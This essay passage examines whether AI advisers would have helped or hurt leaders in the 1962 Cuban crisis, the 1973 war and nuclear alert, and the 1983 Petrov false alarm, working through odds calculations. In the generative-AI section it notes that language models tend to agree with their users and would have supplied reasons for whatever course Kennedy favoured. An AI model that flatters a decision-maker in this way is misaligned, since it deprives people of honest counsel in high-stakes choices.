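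JFK/CBA, the program with 63 rules for Kennedy's beliefs, could at least have failed visibly by recommending an air strike when Kennedy chose a blockade. Berkoff's AI can't fail that way, because he decides what it recommends. He finds only once that it would have made almost no difference to one of Kennedy's faults. In that case, Kennedy's settled belief that obsolete missiles in Turkey were not worth a war needed no correction.

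He also claims that an AI might have detected the missiles earlier by combining intelligence from many sources. The CIA's replay is a rough test of that claim. It applied a formula to the evidence from 1962 and, by mid-September, put the chance that missiles were in Cuba at one in four, even though the analysts already knew the outcome. An AI might well have warned of missiles sooner than people did, but the known evidence would not have allowed it to state in September that they were there.

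The exercise is more useful as a specification, because it produces a list of questions that an adviser should ask in a crisis, including how old the deadline is, who can fire the weapons and whether the other side has received the message. Engineers could build a program to ask these questions, then replay 16 October 1962 to check whether it does so when given only the papers of that day.

### A machine trained on the doctrine of the day

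In late 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that AI should never have the power to decide on nuclear war. Michael O'Hanlon's essay for Brookings defends that agreement by imagining that an AI with this power had existed during the Cold War. He supposes it was trained on the prevailing ideas, doctrines and procedures of its time, perhaps as many invented scenarios.

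In 1962 those ideas included the belief that hostile powers should be kept out of the Western Hemisphere, and the reasoning that made bombing the missile sites look cautious. In O'Hanlon's scenario, the Soviet reply to the bombing then leads to nuclear war. Submarine captains might have used their nuclear torpedoes against American ships, or Soviet troops might have attacked the base at Guantánamo Bay. Because the war would have begun with conventional bombs, O'Hanlon wants the ban to cover any AI decision to attack nuclear weapons, even with conventional ones.

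He applies the same reasoning to the two scares of 1983. A Soviet machine might have taken the false report of five missiles for an attack on the country's leaders and retaliated. An American machine watching the Soviet response to Able Archer would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert, which Perroots advised against.

O'Hanlon's confidence varies more than his conclusion suggests. He writes in one place that it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have matched Petrov's judgement, and in another that an AI-run control centre would likely have got it wrong. For Able Archer, he predicts an alert, which is dangerous but short of war.

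The nuclear doctrine of the time could also have helped a machine recognize the false alarm in the Petrov case. Petrov doubted the warning because a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles. O'Hanlon notes that both superpowers planned massive first strikes in those years. A machine trained on those plans could have flagged the warning as suspect for the same reason, if its designers had also trained it to question satellite warnings rather than just respond to them.

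O'Hanlon also oversimplifies the advisers' views in 1962 when he writes that almost all of them recommended air strikes. Berkoff describes ExComm's members changing their minds several times before they agreed on a recommendation to Kennedy. A machine trained on the opinions of 16 October would have recommended a strike more strongly than one trained on the whole week's debate.

The choice of cases is also a problem. In all three, a person showed restraint and no nuclear war followed. No crisis has yet ended in a nuclear exchange between the superpowers, so there is no case of a person launching by mistake to compare them with. But the Cuban crisis does include smaller human errors that a machine that followed orders would have avoided. On 27 October, Khrushchev's officers shot down a U-2 against his orders, which an automatic system would have followed.

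O'Hanlon concedes at the end that a "very good AI" might have recognised that restraint was the right course in these cases, perhaps better than some people would have, and that AI can serve as a check on human thinking. He objects to trusting a machine with the final decision, which Berkoff does not propose, so they agree on who should decide but disagree about what the AI would have advised.

### Seeing the other side's fears

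The third study takes a position between the other two. Marcus Holmes of William & Mary, an American university, and Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham published it in 2024 in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*. According to the summary in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they want AI to complement human judgement in a crisis like that of 1962, not replace it. AI can analyse data without emotion and help leaders sort out an opponent's possible motives. But it cannot feel fear or trust, which shape what leaders do, so people must keep oversight.

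Motives matter because a state that arms itself out of fear can look like one that is preparing to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to deter an American invasion, but Americans saw them as a threat to their cities. If Khrushchev was acting out of fear, a promise not to invade might matter a great deal to him, and the United States would give up little by making it. If he was using Cuba to gain leverage over Berlin, the same promise might achieve nothing.

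The evidence for Khrushchev's fear was in American files. Berkoff quotes McNamara telling a conference in Moscow in 1989 that a Cuban who had read about the covert American operations against Castro would readily have expected an invasion. An adviser with access to the records of those operations could have made the same point to Kennedy in October 1962. With only the U-2 photographs and Khrushchev's denials, it would have seen that the Soviets were hiding missiles in Cuba and probably concluded that Khrushchev was acting out of ambition.

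But understanding an opponent's fear does not guarantee a good forecast. In their September 1962 estimate, American analysts were largely right that Moscow wanted to protect Castro's government, yet they still thought it unlikely that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba. Holmes and Wheeler's adviser would have been more useful to Kennedy after 16 October, when he was looking for terms that Khrushchev could accept.

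All three studies assume that AI has no emotions, but they judge this differently. O'Hanlon fears a machine without the compassion he sees in Kennedy, Petrov and Perroots. Holmes and Wheeler find its detachment useful, provided that people with feelings make the decision. Berkoff sees emotion mostly as a source of error. Each view can find support in Kennedy's behaviour, since his anger at Khrushchev drew him towards bombing on 16 October and his fear of a war that nobody wanted held him back on the 27th.

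*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, shares some of Holmes and Wheeler's optimism. It plays down the prospect of machines making launch decisions and argues that AI's main effect is to help people think differently about escalation and bargaining.

### The reply from work on generative AI

Researchers who study generative AI, which produces new text, images and scenarios, counter that it may leave leaders seeing fewer options in a crisis.

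One reason is that a generated scenario can be vivid and detailed without being likely. Suppose an AI in October 1962 had written a hundred stories of how the crisis might develop, and forty had ended with missiles fired from Cuba. That forty per cent would reflect the AI's storytelling habits, and it would be a forecast only if someone had shown that those habits matched how real crises develop. A tired president reading forty convincing accounts of Washington's destruction might mistake the figure for a forecast. People also tend to defer to automated advice under pressure, even when other evidence contradicts it.

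The training material may make this worse, because historians write much more about crises that led to war or nearly did than about disputes that officials quietly settled. In 1974, the CIA's reviewers noticed a similar bias in intelligence reporting. An AI trained mostly on accounts of escalation may overestimate how likely escalation is.

Berkoff wanted his AI to counteract advisers who adjust their views to match the president's, but language models also tend to agree with the people who use them. A model that leaned towards Kennedy's opinion would have supplied reasons for an air strike on the morning of 16 October, when he favoured one, and for the quarantine six days later.

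If both sides have such a system, their warnings can reinforce each other. The Americans go to DEFCON 2 as a precaution, and the Soviet AI reports that an attack is now more likely. Soviet forces then raise their own readiness, which the American AI treats as confirmation of its earlier warnings. Each system is reacting to moves the other helped cause, but both present those moves as new evidence of the enemy's intentions.

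These arguments are about what could happen and, like Holmes and Wheeler's work, don't show what an AI would have said in 1962. A designer could reduce some of the dangers, for example by making the AI present the most peaceful explanation of each Soviet move alongside the most hostile one. The effect would still depend on the leader receiving the advice. Johnson, in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that how a leader thinks matters as much as how the AI works. Flexible leaders who think in probabilities and leaders who hold to one doctrine will differ in when they trust, question or override the same advice.

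### The same machine with different instructions

Berkoff and O'Hanlon may be describing the same machine. Berkoff wants its builders to program it with the country's official objectives, interests and grand strategy. A bipartisan committee of scholars and policymakers would agree on its assumptions and keep them behind a "glass door", where anyone could inspect them. He expects that its advice in 1962 would have included a clearer statement of the Monroe Doctrine, the old American policy of keeping outside powers from extending their control in the Americas. A belief close to this doctrine leads O'Hanlon's machine to bomb Cuba. A committee that met in the summer of 1962 would also have drawn on the best experts available, including Sherman Kent and his colleagues, who did not believe that Khrushchev would send the missiles.

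The imagined AI's advice therefore depends on what it learned, which determines how likely it rates each outcome, and on the values its designers gave it, which determine how bad it rates each one. The invented figures used earlier for an invasion of Cuba can separate these two influences. Invading counts as 1 unit of harm, nuclear use adds 1,000, and the adviser compares the expected total with the harm of leaving the missiles in place.

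| Cost the adviser assigns to leaving the missiles | It has learned that nuclear use is 1% likely (expected cost of invading: 11) | It has learned that nuclear use is 5% likely (expected cost of invading: 51) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | Leave them | Leave them |
| 20 units | Invade | Leave them |
| 100 units | Invade | Invade |

What the adviser has learned affects its advice only in the middle row. In the other two rows, the advice depends on values alone, so better information within this range would not change it. O'Hanlon's machine belongs in the bottom row because it treats Soviet missiles in the hemisphere as intolerable. Berkoff's belongs somewhere above it because he made avoiding a confrontation its main goal. Holmes and Wheeler's adviser mostly affects a leader's estimates of the probabilities, by showing how a frightened opponent might react.

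Berkoff has his AI serve the president's objectives by making sure the Navy follows orders. An adviser told only to serve those objectives would not have helped Kennedy change them, as he did during the crisis. On 16 October he wanted to destroy the missiles, and the adviser would have planned the strike. By the 27th he was willing to trade for them, and it would have planned the trade.

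## October 1973: the surprise attack and the nuclear alert

Early in October 1973, American leaders needed advisers to judge whether Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel, and analysts explained away a great deal of evidence that they were. On the night of the 24th, leaders needed advice on whether the Soviet Union was about to send troops to Egypt, and how to respond. A handful of officials acted that night on much less evidence than the analysts had had.

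### The signs before 6 October

The signs of an attack had built up over several months. In May, according to Burr, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau saw a better than even chance of major fighting between Egypt and Israel within six months. That spring CIA sources also obtained parts of a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Brookings' *Enigma* describes a secret flight on 25 September by King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was officially at war with Israel, to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv. Late that month he warned Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, that Syrian forces were taking up attack positions. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) quotes an agent report of 29 September that described a planned assault by at least four Syrian divisions along an 80-kilometre front.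 Three were already in place.

Egypt was meanwhile holding its autumn manoeuvres near the Suez Canal. They were unusual, according to Berkoff, because whole divisions took part for the first time and the army stockpiled live ammunition, cancelled leave and installed a huge communications complex. On 4 October the Soviets began flying their advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. The same day, aerial photographs showed more guns along the canal.

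As late as 4 October, American agencies wrote that major hostilities were "unlikely for the immediate future". According to a report published on the day of the attack, a military initiative made "little sense" for Egypt. In a review of their performance that December, the agencies called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive, and judged their own conclusions "starkly" wrong.

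Most of the signs had an innocent explanation. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, had threatened war repeatedly for two years without starting one, and his army had held similar exercises before. The Soviet evacuation was harder to explain. Analysts guessed that Sadat was expelling the Soviets, as he had done in July 1972. Because Soviet families were leaving Syria too, the analysts also had to suppose that Syria was quarrelling with Moscow at the same time. In fact, Sadat had told the Soviet ambassador on 3 October that war was imminent.

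### A war that Egypt could not win

Israeli intelligence had a theory that made the innocent explanations seem more plausible than they were. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) describes the underlying assumption that Israel's post-1967 borders were so secure that any attack would fail, so nobody would launch one. *The Partial Report of the Israeli Commission of Inquiry* (1974), from the inquiry led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, sets out the theory. Under this theory, Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep into Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israeli analysts expected neither country to have the aircraft before 1975.

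Israelis came to call this theory "the conception". Vanetik and Shalom's Hebrew study of the American failure found that an American, General Daniel Graham, had used the word first. Graham led the team that investigated the failure for William Colby, the head of the CIA. The team began work in November 1973, months before the Agranat Commission reported.

The theory was right that Egypt would lose an all-out war, but Sadat was planning a limited one. He wanted to seize some ground across the canal, break the diplomatic deadlock and draw the United States into negotiations. He had made the basic decision in October 1972. He hid his limited aims even from his ally, President Hafez al-Assad of Syria, who expected a bigger war. Quandt (2023), who ran the Middle East office of the National Security Council staff during the war, warns that the Arab record is still much thinner than the American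 and Israeli ones.

Officials in Washington could have seen that such a war was possible without knowing Sadat's plan. According to the CIA's online introduction to its 1973 documents, its analysts did not explore whether leaders might risk defeat for political ends. Yet the agency's May 1973 estimate had said that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". By October the analysts were treating Egypt's weakness as strong evidence against war, though it was hardly evidence against an attack by a leader who only wanted to restart negotiations.

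### When one agency copies another

American analysts mostly agreed with the Israelis, which made the forecast of peace look better supported than it was. They assumed that Israel would know if an attack was coming and would ask for help. An American briefing from the day before the war, reported by Ynet, repeated the Israeli view that Egypt's manoeuvres were normal and Syria's deployment defensive. Ray Cline, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, later said that the Americans had been partly "brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

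The odds formula from the CIA's 1967 replay shows how much harm this can do. Suppose that the troop movements and other signs, taken alone, make war and peace equally likely, and that a competent agency says "no war" 90 per cent of the time when no war is coming and 30 per cent of the time when one is. The agency is then three times as likely to say "no war" when no war is coming as when one is, so its saying so moves the odds from even to 3 to 1 against war.

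If a second agency reaches the same view independently, the adviser should multiply by three again. If the second agency has merely copied the first, its agreement adds nothing. The adviser's confidence therefore depends on how many of the judgements it believes to be independent:

| How the adviser counts the judgements | Odds against war | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement, which every other agency copied | 3 to 1 | 25% |
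| Two independent judgements | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Four independent judgements | 81 to 1 | 1% |

The error could easily change the advice. Mobilising would be justified only if a surprise attack were more than eighty-one times as bad as an unnecessary mobilisation, instead of more than three times as bad.

Real agencies copy each other only some of the time. If the Americans repeated the Israeli judgement in four cases out of five and thought for themselves in the fifth, their agreement would move the odds against war only from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. A disagreement would matter far more, because an analyst who contradicts the Israelis can't be copying them. On the same figures, the Americans would be seven times as likely to say "war" before an attack as in peacetime, so hearing it from them would change the odds to 7 to 3 in favour of war.

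One such dissenter, a trainee at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, briefed the CIA on 4 October and met with scepticism, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. Kalb and Kalb report in *Twenty Days in October* that by nine in the evening on 5 October, Cline had also concluded that war would break out the next day or sooner. But Kissinger was at a New York hotel, and nobody wanted to disturb him on a Friday night. An adviser that simply counted agencies would have dismissed both dissenters as a small minority, though they were among the few people adding anything to the Israeli view.

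To avoid this, an adviser needs to know how each agency reached its conclusion as well as what it concluded. Even that may not be enough, since two agencies can work separately and still share a false premise. The Americans had their own agents and intercepts but, like the Israelis, they believed Arab armies would not start a war they were bound to lose. A CIA study quoted by VINnews suggests that the Israelis may also have understated their alarm because they feared Kissinger would push them harder towards peace talks.

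Israel's leaders misjudged one of their own sources as well. Israel had planted secret devices to listen to Egyptian military communications, and in the days before the war senior leaders believed the devices were on, but the head of military intelligence had left them off. Suppose that working devices would have picked up preparations for an attack four times out of five. Silence would then be five times as likely in peace as before an attack, and would raise the odds against war from 3 to 1 to 15 to 1. Because the devices were off, their silence was not evidence of peace, and the odds should have stayed at 3 to 1. An adviser could have caught this mistake without any insight into Egypt, by asking when each device had last recorded something.

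### Brezhnev's letter

The second decision came eighteen days into the war, after the ceasefire had broken down and Israeli forces had cut off Egypt's Third Army. On the evening of 24 October, Leonid Brezhnev sent a letter that is filed in the State Department's records as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). He accused Israel of "brazenly" defying both superpowers and proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together. He also warned that Moscow might act alone, but he wrote only of "taking appropriate steps unilaterally" and did not mention troops in that warning.

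Kissinger saw the letter as one of the gravest challenges a Soviet leader had ever made to an American president. At 10:20 that night he told Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, that the Soviets were exploiting Watergate. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," he said. About twenty minutes later he and his colleagues began the meeting that put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3.

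Nixon's role in this is unclear. In his memoirs he claims to have told Haig that words were not enough and the situation called for action, "even the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014) repeats that account in defending the decision. But Burr writes that Nixon did not see the letter until the next day and took no part in the evening's discussions. If Burr is right, an AI adviser built for the president would have been advising someone else during the most dangerous hours of the crisis.

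The officials at the meeting had to decide whether Moscow was preparing to send troops or trying to frighten Washington into restraining Israel. They could not tell from the letter, because Brezhnev might have written much the same words in either case. The other evidence was mixed. The Soviet airlift of weapons to Egypt had stopped early that day, which CounterPunch's *The October War of 1973 Reconsidered* (2013), an opinion piece, lists as one reason to think that no intervention was coming. But the pause also freed transport aircraft to carry soldiers, and Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Radchenko, in *Newly Declassified Documents Show Why the U.S. and the Soviets Came Close*, also points to intelligence about a Soviet ship with nuclear cargo.

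There were good reasons to think Brezhnev was bluffing. CounterPunch notes that Moscow had sent a similar message during the 1967 war. Sadat had publicly asked both superpowers for troops, so Brezhnev was taking up an Egyptian request. His complaint about Israel was also largely justified. Cline wrote to Kissinger on 24 October that the Israelis were violating the ceasefire to isolate the Third Army and had "no real interest" in stopping.

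Two days before Brezhnev's letter arrived, Kissinger had told Meir that Washington would make no "violent protests" if Israeli forces moved during the night while he was flying home. Brezhnev suspected a secret deal. On the evening of the letter, before it arrived, Kissinger also warned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, against supporting a proposal to send Soviet and American troops. "If you want confrontation, we will have to have one," he said. Schlesinger did not know about the leeway given to Israel. An adviser that also did not know would have had more reason than Kissinger to fear a Soviet expedition.

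The evidence supported firmly refusing to let Soviet troops into Egypt and immediately pressing Israel to stop. It also justified some military precautions, because a Soviet landing was possible and would have been very dangerous. There was much less support for a worldwide alert that included Strategic Air Command's nuclear bombers and missiles. Those forces could not have kept Soviet paratroopers out of Cairo, so alerting them made sense mainly as a signal.

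The alert was a badly delivered signal, because the Soviets learned of the threat before they heard any explanation of it. Dobrynin's journal, in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1974), notes that American radio was reporting the alert before anybody from the White House called him. The reports mentioned strategic nuclear forces and the 82nd Airborne Division, and commentators said that officials had given no reason for the order.

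### Did the calm ending justify the alert?

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met in the Kremlin at 11:30 the next morning. A Foreign Ministry official who was there describes the meeting in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. The defence minister and the head of the KGB reported the American alert, and the leaders called it irresponsible. Brezhnev asked how the Americans could think he had threatened them, and what the alert had to do with his letter. The Politburo did not order a Soviet alert.

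Brezhnev's surprise is hard to take at face value, because he had added the sentence about unilateral steps himself. Burr, drawing on the Soviet diplomat Victor Israelyan, says that Brezhnev meant it to put pressure on Washington and that nobody in the Politburo intended to act on it. Moscow's information about the fighting was also out of date because of poor communications, so Brezhnev thought Israel was still attacking when the Americans believed the front was quiet. In an extract published by History News Network, Radchenko concludes from Soviet documents that Moscow's conduct was "simply a case of bad crisis management".

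If that is right, the alert deterred an intervention that nobody had planned. A United Nations emergency force also offered a way to end the crisis, since it would give Sadat outside troops without bringing American and Soviet soldiers face to face. On the night of the 24th, eight non-aligned members of the Security Council had introduced a resolution to create the force, and the council adopted it the next day by 14 votes to 0, as the news agency JTA reported. The alert may have made Moscow readier to accept the force, but the calm ending doesn't show that it did.

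Some invented figures show why the calm ending is weak evidence of whether the alert was wise. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that the Soviets meant to intervene, and that an alert would have stopped them four times out of five. If they did not mean to intervene, suppose the alert had a 1 per cent chance of provoking a dangerous clash. The night then ends calmly 90 per cent of the time without an alert and about 97 per cent of the time with one (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.99), so a calm ending is likely either way.

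On those figures, the alert prevents 8 interventions and causes 0.9 clashes per 100 cases, so it is worth ordering unless a clash would be more than about nine times as bad as an intervention. If the chance that the Soviets meant to intervene is only 2 per cent, the alert prevents 1.6 interventions per 100 cases and still causes almost one clash. The alert is then a mistake if a clash would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as an intervention. The case for the alert therefore depended mostly on how likely a Soviet intervention looked that night.

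Consortium News claims that Kissinger was the only person at the meeting who thought the Soviets were prepared to intervene. His telephone call with Haig suggests that Haig took the danger seriously too. But if most of the others thought the chance of intervention was close to zero, they agreed to an alert that their own estimates did not justify.

### Berkoff's adviser in 1973

Berkoff added his imaginary AI to this crisis, as he had to the Cuban one. He concluded that it would have detected the attack, urged Kissinger to resupply Israel at once, and suggested a less provocative signal than a worldwide alert.

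His best idea about the warning failure is that an AI would have analysed the raw Israeli data independently, instead of accepting Israel's conclusion. This would have reduced the CIA's copying of Israeli judgements, and recommending it doesn't require hindsight. An AI could also have helped with the volume of material. Keeley (2023) notes that the National Security Agency's reports in those years were probably so raw that analysts found them hard to combine.

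Berkoff goes further and writes that with an AI Kissinger "would have seen the inevitable indicators pointing to an Arab attack". He gives no date for the warning, and he does not ask how the same AI would have assessed the earlier Egyptian exercises that did not lead to an attack. He also uses sources that did not exist in 1973. To explain what the CIA would have found had it assessed Sadat's motives, he quotes the autobiography Sadat published in 1977. Elsewhere he calls Sadat's strategy "unforeseeable", although he claims that an AI would have foreseen the attack.

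A rough calculation, again with invented figures, suggests what an adviser could have said from the evidence alone. The odds in early October start at 20 to 1 against an attack. The Egyptian and Syrian build-up multiplies the odds of war by 2, the agent reports of a Syrian plan by 2.5 and the departure of the Soviet families by 4. Together they multiply the odds by 20, which makes them even. Israel's reassurance, counted once, moves them back to 3 to 1 against. That is a 25 per cent chance of war, which is high enough to justify a strong warning.

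Before the families began to leave on 4 October, the same adviser would have put the odds at 12 to 1 against, so its useful warning would have come about two days before the attack. Two days' notice would still have been valuable, because Israel's mobilisation of 100,000 troops took several days once the government ordered it on the morning of the 6th. But it would have left little time for the diplomatic solution that Berkoff expects.

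Even the two days depend on weighing the evacuation of the Soviet families at 4 to 1 as evidence of war. Many analysts at the time thought a quarrel between Moscow and its Arab allies was a more likely explanation. An adviser that agreed with them would have weighed the evacuation at about 1 to 1 and stayed at 12 to 1 against war. The higher figure is easy to choose today because we know why the families left. To test whether an AI could do better, researchers would have to give it the evidence from each of Egypt's exercises without saying which one ended in war, and count its false alarms as well as its successes.

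Berkoff says that Kissinger deliberately delayed resupplying Israel with weapons so that it would be more willing to compromise after the war, and that the AI would have told him to send them immediately, as Nixon wanted. But Burr's documents show Kissinger promising some missiles and equipment as early as 7 October, when he still expected a quick Israeli victory. The Israeli ambassador did not tell him until the 9th that Israel had lost about 500 tanks. On the 12th, according to one account, Kissinger blamed the shortage on "massive sabotage" by the Pentagon. If the Pentagon caused part of the delay, better advice to Kissinger would not have ended it.

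An adviser recommending the airlift should also have warned that Arab oil producers might retaliate, as they did by embargoing the United States and cutting production. Kissinger's staff had listed an embargo among the threats to prepare for on the first day of the war, so the danger was part of the information available. Berkoff leaves the embargo out of his discussion of resupply. He suggests that faster deliveries could have prevented the nuclear alert, because the Soviets would have accepted Israel's superiority sooner. But the alert came about because Israel was winning and had trapped an Egyptian army, and a stronger Israel might have reached that point earlier.

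Berkoff has the AI suggest putting only selected forces on higher alert, which would have kept the news from the public for longer and left Kissinger time to explain himself to Moscow. This option fits the evidence of that night better than the worldwide alert did, and Dobrynin's discovery of the alert from the radio also supports it. The officials had about an hour and worked from the course of action Kissinger favoured. Berkoff reasonably argues that a program that quickly produced two or three alternatives would therefore have been useful, even without special insight into Soviet plans.

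Berkoff's AI would have understood Brezhnev no better than Kissinger did. Berkoff says it would have confirmed Kissinger's belief that the Soviets had "expansionist ideas" in the Middle East, but Israelyan describes a Soviet leadership trying to rescue an ally from defeat. Confirming Kissinger's belief would have strengthened the case for the alert, which Berkoff wanted the AI to soften. To challenge that belief, the AI would have had to tell Kissinger that his own words to Meir might have helped cause the crisis.

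## Autumn 1983: a false alarm, a KGB computer and a NATO exercise

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to decide whether American missiles were on their way to the Soviet Union, compared with the hour or so that Kissinger and his colleagues had to interpret Brezhnev's letter in October 1973. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes Petrov's twelve-hour shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow where a computer searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. The computer reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told the BBC that the alarm was "loud enough to raise a dead man from his grave", according to RFE/RL.

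Petrov doubted the warning mainly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing.

The empty radar screens were weaker evidence than they seem. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015, reports Soviet warning times. Radars around the Soviet border could give about 13 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States, while the satellites and new long-range radars could give about 30. Even in a real attack, the border radars would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour.

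### What Petrov's report could have set off

According to the Advisory Board, probably no more than three Soviet political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and only the top leadership could release the codes that unlocked the long-range missiles. When time was very short, the decision might fall to the general secretary of the Communist Party alone. This process has more steps than some popular accounts describe, which claim that Petrov alone stood between the alarm and a nuclear war. According to bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident*, Soviet doctrine required an immediate retaliatory strike if he passed the warning on.

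Petrov therefore could not have started a war, but he could have left the leaders little time to avoid one. Once officers confirmed an attack, the leaders would have had ten minutes at most to confer, agree and issue orders. About 95 per cent of the missiles in silos could launch at a few minutes' notice. The general secretary, Yuri Andropov, was a former head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. His kidneys failed in late September.

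### How the error rate decides the answer

The odds formula from the CIA's 1967 replay shows how an adviser could have assessed the warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of an American attack on any given night are 1 to 10,000, that a real attack would appear as only five missiles 1 per cent of the time, and that the satellites give a false warning of this kind on one night in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.001, or 10, so the warning raises the odds of an attack to 1 to 1,000, and the adviser should call it a false alarm.

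Now suppose the adviser believes that an attack would have a 50 per cent chance of consisting of five missiles, and that the satellites go wrong only one night in a million. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.000001, or 500,000, and the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of an attack.

| How often the satellites give a false warning like this | Odds of attack if a real one shows only five missiles 1% of the time | Odds of attack if a real one shows only five missiles 50% of the time |
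|---|---|---|
| One night in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 20 |
| One night in a million | Even | 50 to 1 |

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles changes the odds by a factor of 50, but the error rate changes them by a factor of 1,000. His argument was also weaker than it sounds today. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for the British, reported that Soviet leaders feared a "decapitating" strike on their command by Pershing II missiles, which NATO was about to deploy in West Germany. An adviser whose assumptions reflected that fear might have rated a five-missile attack as entirely plausible.

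Nobody knew how often the satellites would give a false warning. They had begun covering all the American missile fields only that year. No amount of testing could have confirmed a rate as low as one false warning in a million nights, or one in about 2,700 years. A year without a false warning would have shown only that the rate was probably below about one in 120 nights.

Not knowing the satellites' error rate is a reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose the adviser is 90 per cent sure that the satellites give a false alarm one night in a million, but allows a 10 per cent chance that they do so one night in 1,000. The average is about one night in 10,000, and the higher rate accounts for nearly all of it. Even if the adviser finds a five-missile attack plausible, the odds of a real attack fall from 50 to 1 in favour to about 2 to 1 against. Those odds are still frightening, but they are a reason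 to wait for the radars.

An adviser could also go wrong by counting the five reported launches as five separate pieces of evidence. If each report had a one in 1,000 chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all five were false would be one in a million billion, and an attack would look certain. The usual explanation for the alarm, which bad.technology repeats, is that the satellite system mistook sunlight for missiles. One patch of sunlight could have caused all five reports, much as several agencies based their forecasts of peace in 1973 on one Israeli judgement.

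### RYAN's score for Soviet power

The KGB's RYAN programme, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to warn of an attack long before any missile left its silo. At least part of RYAN existed, unlike the advisers that Berkoff and O'Hanlon imagined.

The Advisory Board describes a computer model that the KGB began using in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated the data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The model calculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and the Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

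| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical level, below which the KGB and the military would warn the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The KGB computer's score measured Soviet weakness, but the leaders needed to know about American intentions. KGB analysts inferred intentions from weakness by assuming that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. They could have checked this assumption against October 1962, when the United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union and Kennedy still chose a quarantine. One case could not disprove it, but it should have made them less sure.

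The scale also made any American rearmament look threatening. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stood still, the score would fall from 60 to 45, whether the president was rearming because he feared the Soviet Union or because he planned to attack it.

The model may have been a reasonably accurate measure of Soviet weakness. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans needed. The board suspected that the score impressed Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. It reported a claim, in a partly redacted passage, that the Soviet Union would have struck first within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that military plans depended on the score, and could not tell how much the Politburo relied on it.

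### Officers who sent what Moscow asked for

RYAN also relied on people. In May 1981 Andropov, then still head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He made warning of a nuclear attack their first priority. In February 1983 headquarters ordered its London office and others in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. This should have solved a problem the CIA's reviewers had noticed in 1974, that quiet weeks went unreported.

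Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* lists many of the signs that officers were supposed to look for, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, blood donor drives, museums closing to move their collections to safety, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Advisory Board adds movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Any of these might accompany preparations for war, but most also happen in peacetime.

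None of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed an American attack was near, but they sent what they could find. One report described a local blood donor campaign, which matched an item on Moscow's list, and headquarters praised the report in March 1984 as especially interesting. That month the head of the London office had a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise cabled to Moscow as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. KGB officers did not normally name their sources in such reports, so headquarters could not easily tell how much of its secret intelligence came from the British press.

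Jones reports in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that Gordievsky called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Headquarters demanded alarming information, was alarmed by what it received and then demanded more.

The odds formula shows how the demand weakened the evidence. Suppose that officers using their own judgement send an alarming report in 60 per cent of fortnights when an attack is coming and in 10 per cent when it is not. Each report multiplies the odds of an attack by 6. Four in a row, if independent, multiply them by about 1,300 and turn odds of 1 to 10,000 into about 1 to 8. Once Moscow insists on such reports, the officers might send one in 95 per cent of fortnights before an attack and in 90 per cent of peaceful ones. Four reports then multiply the odds by only about 1.2. An adviser that had learned from reports sent before the demand, and still multiplied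 the odds by 6 each time, would become steadily more certain that an attack was coming, although nobody was planning one.

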